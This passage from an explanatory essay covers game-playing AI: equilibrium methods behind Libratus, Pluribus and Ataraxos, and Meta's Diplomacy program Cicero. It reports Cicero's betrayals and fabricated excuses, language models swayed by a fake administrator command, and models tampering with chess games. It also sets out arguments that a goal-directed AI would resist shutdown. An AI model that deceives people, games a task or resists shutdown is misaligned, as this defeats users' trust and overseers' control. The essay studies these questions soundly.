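Straka and colleagues found something similar in the Generals.io agent. After the armies had met but before the enemy base was visible, one part of the network focused on the correct three-by-three block of the map on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent expected by chance. They call this consistent with a belief about where the base is, but they too do not claim that it drives the agent's moves. The agent's record of what it has seen resets to zero when the game ends.

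A program can also store its plans explicitly. *SAGA* (2026) describes a strategy-game agent, built from language models, that writes down its goals. It reviews them every six turns, or sooner in an emergency such as the loss of a city. After each game, one of the models writes a post-mortem. The agent carries those lessons into the next game, but uses them to set goals for the game it is playing.

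## How can a program beat poker professionals without modelling them?

Good poker players notice who bluffs too often or folds too easily, and they change their own play to profit from it. Researchers call this opponent modelling. Pluribus beat professionals without it, and its two-player predecessor, Libratus, did almost none. Both programs build on a result from game theory that some games have a strategy so well balanced that an opponent gains nothing by studying it.

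### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann published this result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many possible moves. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and let $u$ be player 1's average winnings. Then

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v$$

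On the left, player 1 announces a strategy and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 announces first. If both choose well, player 1 averages $v$, the value of the game, in either case, so announcing first is no disadvantage.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" will lose, but one who announces a plan to pick each move at random with equal probability will break even on average, whatever the opponent does. When both players choose this way, they are in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

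Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, explain that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat. Nebel and Mattmüller note in *Game Theory* that in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even when both players use equilibrium strategies. Swapping seats cancels out this loss.

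The theorem answers part of the objection from conflict, that an enemy remembers earlier engagements and plans for later ones. Suppose a program plays the same equilibrium strategy in 100 matches. Its expected score is at least $v$ in each match, so its expected total is at least $100v$, however the opponent uses earlier matches to plan later ones. An opponent who deliberately loses ten matches to study the program gives up those points and learns nothing that can push the program's expected score below $v$ in later matches. The program has this guarantee without remembering the opponent or planning beyond the current match.

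This argument depends on every match starting afresh. If a lost skirmish leaves an army with fewer troops for the next one, the skirmishes are not separate games. One could treat the whole campaign as a single game, but then the program needs a strategy for all of it, and its task lasts as long as the campaign.

### What safety costs

Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always picks rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every round, until they noticed and switched to scissors.

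Compromises have the same problem. Suppose the program picks paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. It wins an average of 0.25 per round against a player who always picks rock, but loses 0.25 per round to one who always picks scissors. In this game, an opponent who only pretends to have a habit can win as much from a player as the player stood to gain by exploiting it.

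Equilibrium play is more profitable in poker because many choices in poker are simply bad. A player who keeps paying to stay in with hopeless cards loses money to an equilibrium strategy, even if the program never detects the mistake. Opponent modelling could still win more from a weak player. But Brown and Sandholm note that, except in small games, existing methods needed too many hands to match people's ability to exploit opponents, and that only certain restricted methods avoid making the program exploitable too.

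### Regret matching

The theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but a program still has to find one. Poker programs do this using regret. An action's regret is what it would have earned against the opponent's move, minus what the player actually earned. In regret matching, the program adds up each action's regret over all past rounds. It then chooses only among actions with positive totals, each with a probability proportional to its total.

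The first two rounds below come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013). A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each group of three numbers is for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Program | Opponent | Regret from this round | Total regret | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
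| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 1, paper would have drawn instead of losing, an improvement of 1, and scissors would have won, an improvement of 2. The program is therefore most likely to play scissors in round 2.

This method works poorly against a real opponent. By the time the program has corrected one bias, it has acquired another, and anyone who knows the method can compute the same totals to find the current bias. Before round 2, rock and scissors are equally good replies to the program's probabilities, and before round 3 scissors is the best reply. The opponent in the table plays rock and then scissors, and wins both rounds.

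The method works in self-play, where both sides use it and neither needs to win. The probabilities keep swinging from round to round, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. After three rounds the average is about 17 per cent rock, 39 per cent paper and 44 per cent scissors, and after many rounds each gets close to a third.

The average strategy is safe, even though the individual strategies aren't, because both players have low regret. Suppose player 1 won an average of $w$ per round in training, and both players' average regret is below some small number $\epsilon$. Player 1's low regret means that no single strategy would have averaged more than $w+\epsilon$ against player 2's play, so the value of the game is at most $w+\epsilon$. Player 2's low regret means that no single strategy for player 2 would have held player 1 below $w-\epsilon$. Player 1's average strategy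 therefore secures at least $w-\epsilon$ against anyone, which is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible guarantee. As training continues, $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker players make a series of decisions without knowing exactly what situation they are in. A player holding two kings sees the same thing whether the opponent has two aces or two threes. Situations that a player can't tell apart form an information set, and the player has to use the same strategy in all of them.

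Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced a way to apply regret matching to each information set separately. For an information set $I$ and an action $a$, the method tracks

$$R^T(I,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)\left[u^{t}(I,a)-u^{t}(I)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds of training so far. The bracket is the regret, which is what the player would expect to win from $I$ by always choosing $a$ there, minus what the current strategy would win. The weight $\pi^{t}_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $I$, assuming the player does everything possible to get there. This assumption makes the regret "counterfactual". Without it, a program that had stopped entering some situation would also stop learning how to handle it.

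In Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. They take turns to pass or bet another chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 and passes, and player 2 bets. At the start of training, both players bet or pass at random, so player 2 is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3. Matching the bet wins or loses two chips, for an average of zero, while giving up loses one. Player 1 currently does each half the time, for an average of −0.5, so matching the bet has a regret of 0.5 and giving up has a regret of −0.5. The chance of player 1 getting the 2, and player 2 then betting, is 1/6. Multiplying by this chance gives weighted regrets of 1/12 for matching the bet and −1/12 for giving up.

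In the next round, the program, as player 1, therefore always matches the bet with a 2. Bluffing with the 1 now loses money, so player 2's side of the program learns to do it less. But if player 2 bets only with the 3, matching the bet becomes a mistake, and once player 1 stops matching, bluffing pays off again. Averaged over many rounds, player 2 ends up bluffing with the 1 one time in three. At that rate, player 1 does equally well by matching or giving up, so it can't exploit player 2's bluffing. The program has learned to bluff without a model of any particular person to deceive.

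Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so the program can reduce regret at each set separately. They tested the method on two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and grouped similar cards to shrink the game from about 10<sup>18</sup> situations to about 10<sup>12</sup>. After two billion rounds, the best possible opponent in the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program's strategy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. This amount is the strategy's exploitability within the simplified game. An opponent who used distinctions that the grouping had erased might have done better, and later programs had to address this weakness.

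### Libratus

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Over four rounds of betting, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player version that Libratus played has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to work through even once. Brown and Sandholm (2017) dealt with this by dividing the program into three modules.

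Before the match, the first module solved a simplified version of the game that included only some bet sizes and, in the later rounds, treated similar hands as the same. It used self-play with counterfactual regret minimisation to produce a "blueprint", a strategy that is detailed for the first two betting rounds and rough after that.

The second module worked out a finer strategy during play, usually from the third betting round onwards. This is risky in a game with hidden cards. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent would keep following the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus instead gave an imaginary opponent a choice, for each possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking what that hand would have earned under the blueprint. It then looked for the strategy that made playing on least attractive. In small test games,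 this safe method cut exploitability by more than a factor of four. The older method reduced it even more in one game but made it far worse in another.

The second module also computed a new reply to any bet that the simplified game lacked, instead of rounding the bet to a size the game included. This module accounts for much of the program's strength. The blueprint alone played about as well as the best earlier poker program, while the version with both modules beat that earlier program by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory opening bets).

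The third module repaired weaknesses overnight. Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets in the first betting round, and the professionals could exploit the rounding errors. Each evening the program picked several new bet sizes to add, based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the sizes it already covered. It computed replies overnight and added those that were ready by morning, so the professionals' search for weaknesses guided its improvements.

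Brown and Sandholm distinguish Libratus's method from opponent modelling, which usually means finding an opponent's mistakes and adjusting to profit from them. Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill, then filled them with strategies meant to work against anyone. Some of these repairs were a partial exception, because they assumed that opponents would keep using a particular bet size. Libratus used them only while that was mostly true.

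In January 2017, four specialists in the two-player game played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days for a share of a $200,000 prize pool. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and finished ahead of each of them. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.0002.

Libratus shows that a program can improve between sessions without having lasting aims. AlphaGo's developers decided when to retrain it, whereas Libratus repaired its strategy automatically every night. It carried information from one day to the next, but only about how to answer certain bets. Its developers had chosen in advance which weaknesses it would look for and how it would fix them.

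### Pluribus

Pluribus extended the approach to six players. It too began with a blueprint computed through self-play, without any human games, and followed it for most decisions in the first betting round. In later rounds, it searched for a better strategy during play.

The kind of search AlphaGo used fails when information is hidden. Suppose one player secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors before the other does. If the search models the second player as choosing evenly at random, all three moves are worth zero, so it may settle on always playing rock. The second player can then win by switching to paper. Pluribus guards against this by letting every player in its search choose among four ways of continuing: its precomputed blueprint strategy, or versions of it that fold, call (match a bet) or raise more often. Lopsided strategies then do badly within the search, because opponents can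 choose a continuation that exploits them.

Pluribus also has to avoid giving away its cards. If it bet only with the best possible hand, the other players would fold whenever it bet. It therefore calculates how it would play every hand it could be holding and balances its bets across all of them before acting on the hand it has. This calculation accounts for what its bets would reveal in general, without tracking what a particular player has noticed.

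In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each day it faced five professionals from a group of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The group included the four who had played Libratus. Aliases stayed the same throughout, so the professionals could track how each player behaved, including Pluribus, whose strategy never changed. After a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Brown and Sandholm call a very high win rate at that level.

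The statistical evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. The standard error was 25, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97. The published p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A second experiment supports the result. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won by an average of 32, with a standard error of 15. The copies could not team up on purpose, because none of them knew who the other players were.

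### Why the guarantee fails with three players

Nobody knows an efficient general method for computing an equilibrium in games with more than two players. Counterfactual regret minimisation still reduces each player's average regret, but the resulting strategies need not form an equilibrium. Even if a program found an equilibrium, it could still lose on average, because the other players might be following a different equilibrium.

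*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game that illustrates this. Three people sell lemonade on an island with 12 places to stand around its edge, numbered like the hours on a clock. All three choose a place at the same time, and customers walk to the nearest stand. Each seller earns, in dollars, the distance in places to the next seller on one side plus the distance to the next seller on the other, so the three always share $24.

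If the sellers stand at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each earns $8 and none can do better by moving alone. This is an equilibrium, but so is every other even spacing. Suppose Alice has 12, 4 and 8 in mind and stands at 12. Bob has 1, 5 and 9 in mind and stands at 1. Candy has 2, 6 and 10 in mind and stands at 2. Each has followed an equilibrium, but Bob is squeezed between the others and earns $2, while they earn $11 each.

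This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is safe against anything the other does. With three players, two can also work together against the third. For example, if Alice and Bob stand opposite each other, Candy earns $6 wherever she goes, and Alice and Bob share the other $18.

When Zinkevich and colleagues ran competitions for programs playing this game over 100 rounds, success depended on finding a partner. Two of the three programs stood opposite each other in 67.6 per cent of rounds in the first competition and 96.7 per cent in the second. In a preliminary tournament, a program that never moved had beaten several sophisticated ones. Its predictability may have helped by giving the other programs something to coordinate with, whereas a program that predictable would lose badly at two-player rock-paper-scissors.

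Poker gives players fewer opportunities to cooperate. Most players usually fold early in a hand, and the rules forbid teaming up. The experiment also hid the professionals' identities and paid them according to their own results, which made joint play against Pluribus difficult. These conditions may explain why a method designed for two players worked so well with six, but no theorem guarantees this. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this, and their practical goal was to beat strong human players consistently. Pluribus met that goal in one kind of game, which is little evidence of how its method would perform in games where alliances decide the outcome.

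### Ataraxos

The poker methods also depend on players having fairly little hidden information. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 different pairs of private cards. In Stratego, a two-player war game played on a board, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. A piece's rank is revealed only when it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash learned to play Stratego well (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*), but the best human players were still better.

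Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). It learns by self-play with neural networks, one for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. Self-play tends to go in circles, like the program that learned paper, then scissors, then rock again. Regret matching handles this by averaging over all past strategies. Ataraxos instead damps the circling throughout training with a penalty that pulls the networks back towards random play and other limits that keep each change to their weights small. The developers begin with a strong penalty and large changes and gradually reduce both. If they weaken the penalty too fast, the program improves quickly at first but then becomes predictable and often easy to exploit.

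During a game, another network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned only from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it doesn't model the particular opponent. It estimates which pieces Ataraxos would probably have if it had made the opponent's moves. For each decision, the program samples possible arrangements from this network and plays out the candidate moves 40 turns ahead, with its own move network choosing for both sides. It then treats the results as one more round of training for that decision, and picks its move at random according to the improved probabilities.

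Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. The team paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and told him that the program would not adapt to his play. He could therefore try something, see how Ataraxos responded, and come back days later with a new plan against the same strategy. Another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program.

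Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Good Stratego players deliberately randomize a lot, so they often lose individual games, and margins between top players are usually thin. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. A version for Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

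Niemeijer's match is the most direct test described here of whether a fixed strategy can withstand a person who studies it, but it was small. One expert played 20 games and had no copy of the program to practise on. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a strategy for a game as large as Stratego, so the program could still have a weakness that would take longer to find, as happened with Go programs that had seemed unbeatable. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people were already learning to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs after more practice against them, and suggested that this was because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The minimax theorem protects a program that plays an equilibrium strategy, but in a large game an opponent may find where the program falls short of one.

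## What did Cicero need in order to win a game of alliances?

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game about Europe just before the First World War. A player without allies can rarely advance, so Cicero had to predict what people expect from an ally. Pluribus did not need allies because the rules of poker forbid teaming up.

### A game that requires allies

Seven players each control one European power. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player wins outright by holding 18 of them. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, in which no promise is binding. Everyone then reveals their orders at the same time.

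A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. One unit attacking one defender usually fails, but an attacker with support can push the defender out. Players therefore spend much of the conversation asking their neighbours for support, and a neighbour may agree and then do something else.

Most games end without an outright winner. When this happened in Cicero's games, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held, so 12 centres earned four times as much as six. The shares added up to 100 per cent, so the average across the seven players was 14.3 per cent.

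### Why self-play alone fails

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play. DORA played Diplomacy without conversation, so players could signal only through their moves. The team first tested it on a two-player variant, France against Austria. Top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games, but it still took 87 per cent of the points over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

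With seven players, self-play worked much less well. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11 per cent, which is below average. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent. DORA was strong when the other players played as it did. Even when two versions of DORA came from separate training runs, a single copy of either scored between 3 and 8 per cent among six copies of the other.

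Suppose France and Germany want to take a region together. France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support. Either plan works only if both players choose it, because a support order has to match the move exactly. A program that trains only against copies of itself will settle on some convention, but nothing in its training pushes it towards the one people use. The lemonade sellers had the same problem when each followed a different equilibrium.

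More computing power would not fix this. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A program that learned to negotiate with copies of itself would almost certainly not use English. They also entered DORA in a tournament of 200 games without conversation, each with one program and six people. DORA finished 32nd of the 43 players who completed at least five games.

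### Planning that stays close to human play

The obvious alternative is to imitate people, but a network trained to copy experts usually plays worse than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. For each player, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

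The first sum is the expected value of the policy, where $Q(a)$ is the value of move $a$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from $\tau$, the network's prediction of what a person would do. It grows when the policy often chooses moves that people rarely make. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the values are fixed, the best policy is

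$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The program divides each result by the sum of all the results to get probabilities. In an example with invented figures, a player has three possible moves, and the value of each move is the share of the final score the player can expect from it.

| Move | Human prediction $\tau$ | Value $Q$ | Policy with $\lambda=0.1$ | Policy with $\lambda=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
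| Support an ally | 70% | 0.20 | 71% | 9% |
| Hold | 25% | 0.15 | 15% | Under 1% |
| Attack the ally | 5% | 0.30 | 14% | 91% |

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the three results before division are $0.70e^{2}=5.17$, $0.25e^{1.5}=1.12$ and $0.05e^{3}=1.00$. They add up to 7.30, of which 5.17 is 71 per cent. Attacking is worth 0.10 more than supporting, so the formula multiplies the odds of attacking rather than supporting by $e^{0.10/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 with the heavier penalty and 148 with the lighter one. The policy with the heavier penalty describes a player who will probably keep their word but might not, and the policy with the lighter one describes a player who nearly always takes the better move.

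In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other players do at the same time. Cicero's algorithm therefore works in rounds, updating each player's predicted policy in response to the others' until the predictions settle.

The two aims conflict less than one might expect. AlphaGo's search already favours moves with a high prior, which has much the same effect as the penalty. Jacob and colleagues ran a search of this kind with networks trained on human games of chess and Go. It predicted human moves better than the networks alone did, because people also plan. With some settings, it also beat those networks in more than 90 per cent of games.

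The 2022 tournament also included two versions of Diplodocus, a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained with a variant of piKL. When predicting other players' moves, Diplodocus applied a range of penalties for departing from human play, some of them heavy. It applied only a very light penalty when choosing its own moves, so it could play less like a human than it predicted others would. The two versions finished first and third, although their margins over the best human players were within the statistical error.

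### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero added conversation to this method. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a loop that it ran throughout each negotiation period:

1. **Predict.** For each opponent, a network trained on human games estimates their likely orders from the board, recent moves and their conversation with Cicero. The planner then shifts these estimates towards orders that would benefit the opponent. It uses only the conversation the two share, since England cannot know what Cicero has privately agreed with Germany.
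2. **Choose.** Cicero picks the orders that should do best against these predictions, with a light penalty ($\lambda=0.003$) for orders that a person would be unlikely to give after the same conversation.
3. **Form an intent.** An intent is a set of orders for a message to be about. It contains Cicero's own orders for the turn and, out of the orders the recipient might plausibly give, those that would help Cicero most.
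4. **Write.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters produces candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. **Filter.** Other models discard candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.
6. **Replan.** Cicero repeats the calculation every time it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits its latest orders.

The developers illustrated this with three versions of a position in which Cicero, playing France, was stuck in a fight with England and had proposed a truce. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English withdrawal at 85 per cent and pulled back. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first at Edinburgh. When England agreed on condition that Cicero leave two of its regions empty, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies where they were.

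Cicero had no separate test for lies in these conversations. It discounted a promise when breaking it would pay the person who made it.

Cicero learned its position values through self-play, in which piKL kept its copies close to human play. These games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. The developers relied instead on the human data, in which players' moves reflected what they had said to each other.

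Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. That put it in the top tenth of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program.

### What its alliances consisted of

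The league hid usernames during games, so a player whom Cicero had betrayed in one game could not recognise it in a later one. Cicero also could not benefit from a reputation for reliability, and its alliances had to start and end within a single game.

Even within a match, Cicero did not plan how its relationships with other players would develop. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not work out how they might affect an ally's trust later on. Trust still affected its plans through the record of messages and recent moves. If Cicero and Italy had been cooperating, that record made further cooperation look more likely, and Cicero planned accordingly.

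Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes one consequence in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to attack someone, the filter rejected every honest message as too damaging to its position, so Cicero went silent. In the next round it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". People often write this after a silence, and the language model had presumably learned it from them. Players tended to forgive Cicero and keep cooperating, but the excuse stopped working if Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

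Diplodocus managed something similar without words. In one game, it moved into territory belonging to Zijlstra, then made up for this by repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need it. When he started cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus searched only one turn ahead, but its estimates of each position's value came from complete training games and covered the longer term.

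This bears on the objection that a patient enemy can behave well until people trust it and then betray them. A program can do that with no goal beyond the match, and perhaps with no stored plan to betray anyone, as long as it gains the trust and breaks it within the same match.

A league where players could see each other's names would be a harder test for Cicero. A betrayal that gains it five centres in one game might lose it allies in the next ten, and its reward doesn't account for those later games.

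There is some evidence that people treat such a program differently when they know they are facing one. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people knew they were facing a program and marked their own lies. They marked 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to each other (2.0 per cent). The researchers think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges. If they are right, Cicero's lack of a lasting memory encouraged people to lie to it.

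### The dispute over honesty

Cicero's developers called it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, as saying that they had designed it to "never intentionally backstab". Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player on the team, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*).

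Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the game transcripts and, in *AI Deception*, called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone moved in there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made the agreement with Germany before the promise to England. They also cite a ten-minute outage, which Cicero explained by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

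The loop explains how both sides could have a reasonable argument. When Cicero sends a message, the loop ties it to the orders Cicero then plans to give that turn. Cicero can change those orders a minute later without having to send a correction. The filter for messages that would hurt Cicero's position also hides hostile plans by design. The filter for contradictions caught only about 65 per cent of them in a small test.

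Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans. The planner supplied orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitated people supplied the orders for later turns. Cicero's promise to defend England might have come from that network, imitating what a friendly France would say. Park and colleagues do not trace which part of the program produced the promise.

They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. Cicero fits this definition, which does not require the program to have beliefs or goals. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also concludes that Cicero was deceptive, based on what it caused other players to accept, but acknowledges that Cicero's developers had aimed for honesty.

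Park and colleagues also call the deception premeditated, which is harder to establish because it suggests that Cicero held on to a plan to betray England. Cicero recalculated its orders after every message, but its conversation with Germany stayed in the history it used for each new prediction. That may have kept the plan going, but we can't tell from the transcript alone.

Cicero appeared to break fewer promises than its human opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare what players said they would do with their final orders. It flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged messages were real broken promises, so the differences are uncertain. People still suspected lies from Cicero about twice as often as from each other.

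Cicero was "largely honest" in the sense that its messages largely matched its plans when it sent them, but the phrase is misleading if it suggests that an ally could rely on Cicero.

### How much the talking helped

Cicero won 20 of the same 24 games, but copies of it filled about four of the seven seats in an average game, so one of them would have won about 14 games by chance. Supply centre counts are better evidence. Playing as Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, while people finished with 1.0. Playing as Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

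Cicero was much less impressive as a negotiator. Human players entered their planned orders before each round of talks, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could see when a suggestion changed someone's mind. People took up 21.1 per cent of other people's suggestions to change their orders, but only 10.9 per cent of Cicero's.

The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three talked normally, in others they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The best condition yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called Cicero's talk "garbage" in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

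That claim goes further than the experiment supports. Copies of Cicero make similar predictions about one another and may coordinate without messages, but people might well turn on a neighbour who never answers. Still, the results suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, and that its conversation only needed to be good enough to keep people cooperating.

### Language models at the board

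Cicero's language model could not have played well without the planner. By 2025, general-purpose language models were playing full games of Diplomacy with no special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board to these models in text and lists the legal moves. Each model also has a private diary and a label for every other player, from "enemy" to "ally", which give it a written record of its relationships that Cicero did not have.

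Duffy and colleagues tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was clear without negotiation, but small enough to be chance with it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, which held fewer supply centres when the players could talk. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline, so the pattern doesn't hold for all language models. In the same tests, models often kept to simple patterns of communication after a betrayal instead of changing strategy.

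These models respond strongly to instructions. One small model won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with a prompt to attack constantly. The models can also be easy to manipulate. In another of Duffy's experiments, Turkey had to win over six players, all copies of one small model, that regarded it as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. A command from a fake administrator succeeded about as often as the most successful of these tactics and shifted allegiances more than twice as far.

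Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model to negotiate. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for behaviours that became more common as a model trained on Diplomacy, and one of them was proposing alliances against a shared enemy in "us versus them" terms.

How useful such habits are depends on the scoring. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) has language models play Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each year for having more supply centres than units. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no single winner. Two neighbours who trust each other can both disband their armies and score more, so a program that had learned to wait for an ally to become vulnerable would miss out on points.

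## Does a program that plays to win have a goal?

People who watch these programs tend to say that AlphaGo wanted to win, or that Diplodocus was waiting for its chance. This may only be a convenient way of talking, but some well-known warnings about AI assume that a system has a goal and predict from that what it will do outside its task.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied this reasoning to chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play when it is off. His *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) predicts that such a robot would also break into other machines to copy itself, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors.

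Some language models told to win at chess have tampered with the game, but AlphaGo and ordinary chess engines don't do this. Either the engines have no goals, or they have a kind of goal that doesn't lead to tampering.

### Wanting as steering

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Someone playing a strong chess engine can't follow its millions of calculations, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming it will find a good reply. Dennett considered that reason enough to say the engine wants to win.

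Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes a similar view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in would. A chess program also wants to win in this sense, because winning means steering the board towards checkmate however the opponent moves.

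By this definition, any program that reliably beats adapting opponents wants to win. Soares goes further and argues that being able to complete long tasks in a surprising world is more or less the same as wanting things. He worries that a system good at removing obstacles will treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

That last step depends on the range of obstacles the program steers around. AlphaGo adjusts its play to any move its opponent makes, but does nothing about a technician reaching for the power switch. In Soares's sense, it wants to win at Go but not to stay switched on. He can accept this because he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

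The definition also makes it hard to tell which system wants something. Suppose someone asks a language model for the next step towards some target, carries it out, reports what went wrong and asks again. Together, the person and the model keep returning to the target. But the model answers each question separately and would help just as readily with a different target. The persistence comes from the person who keeps asking, as in Drexler's model.

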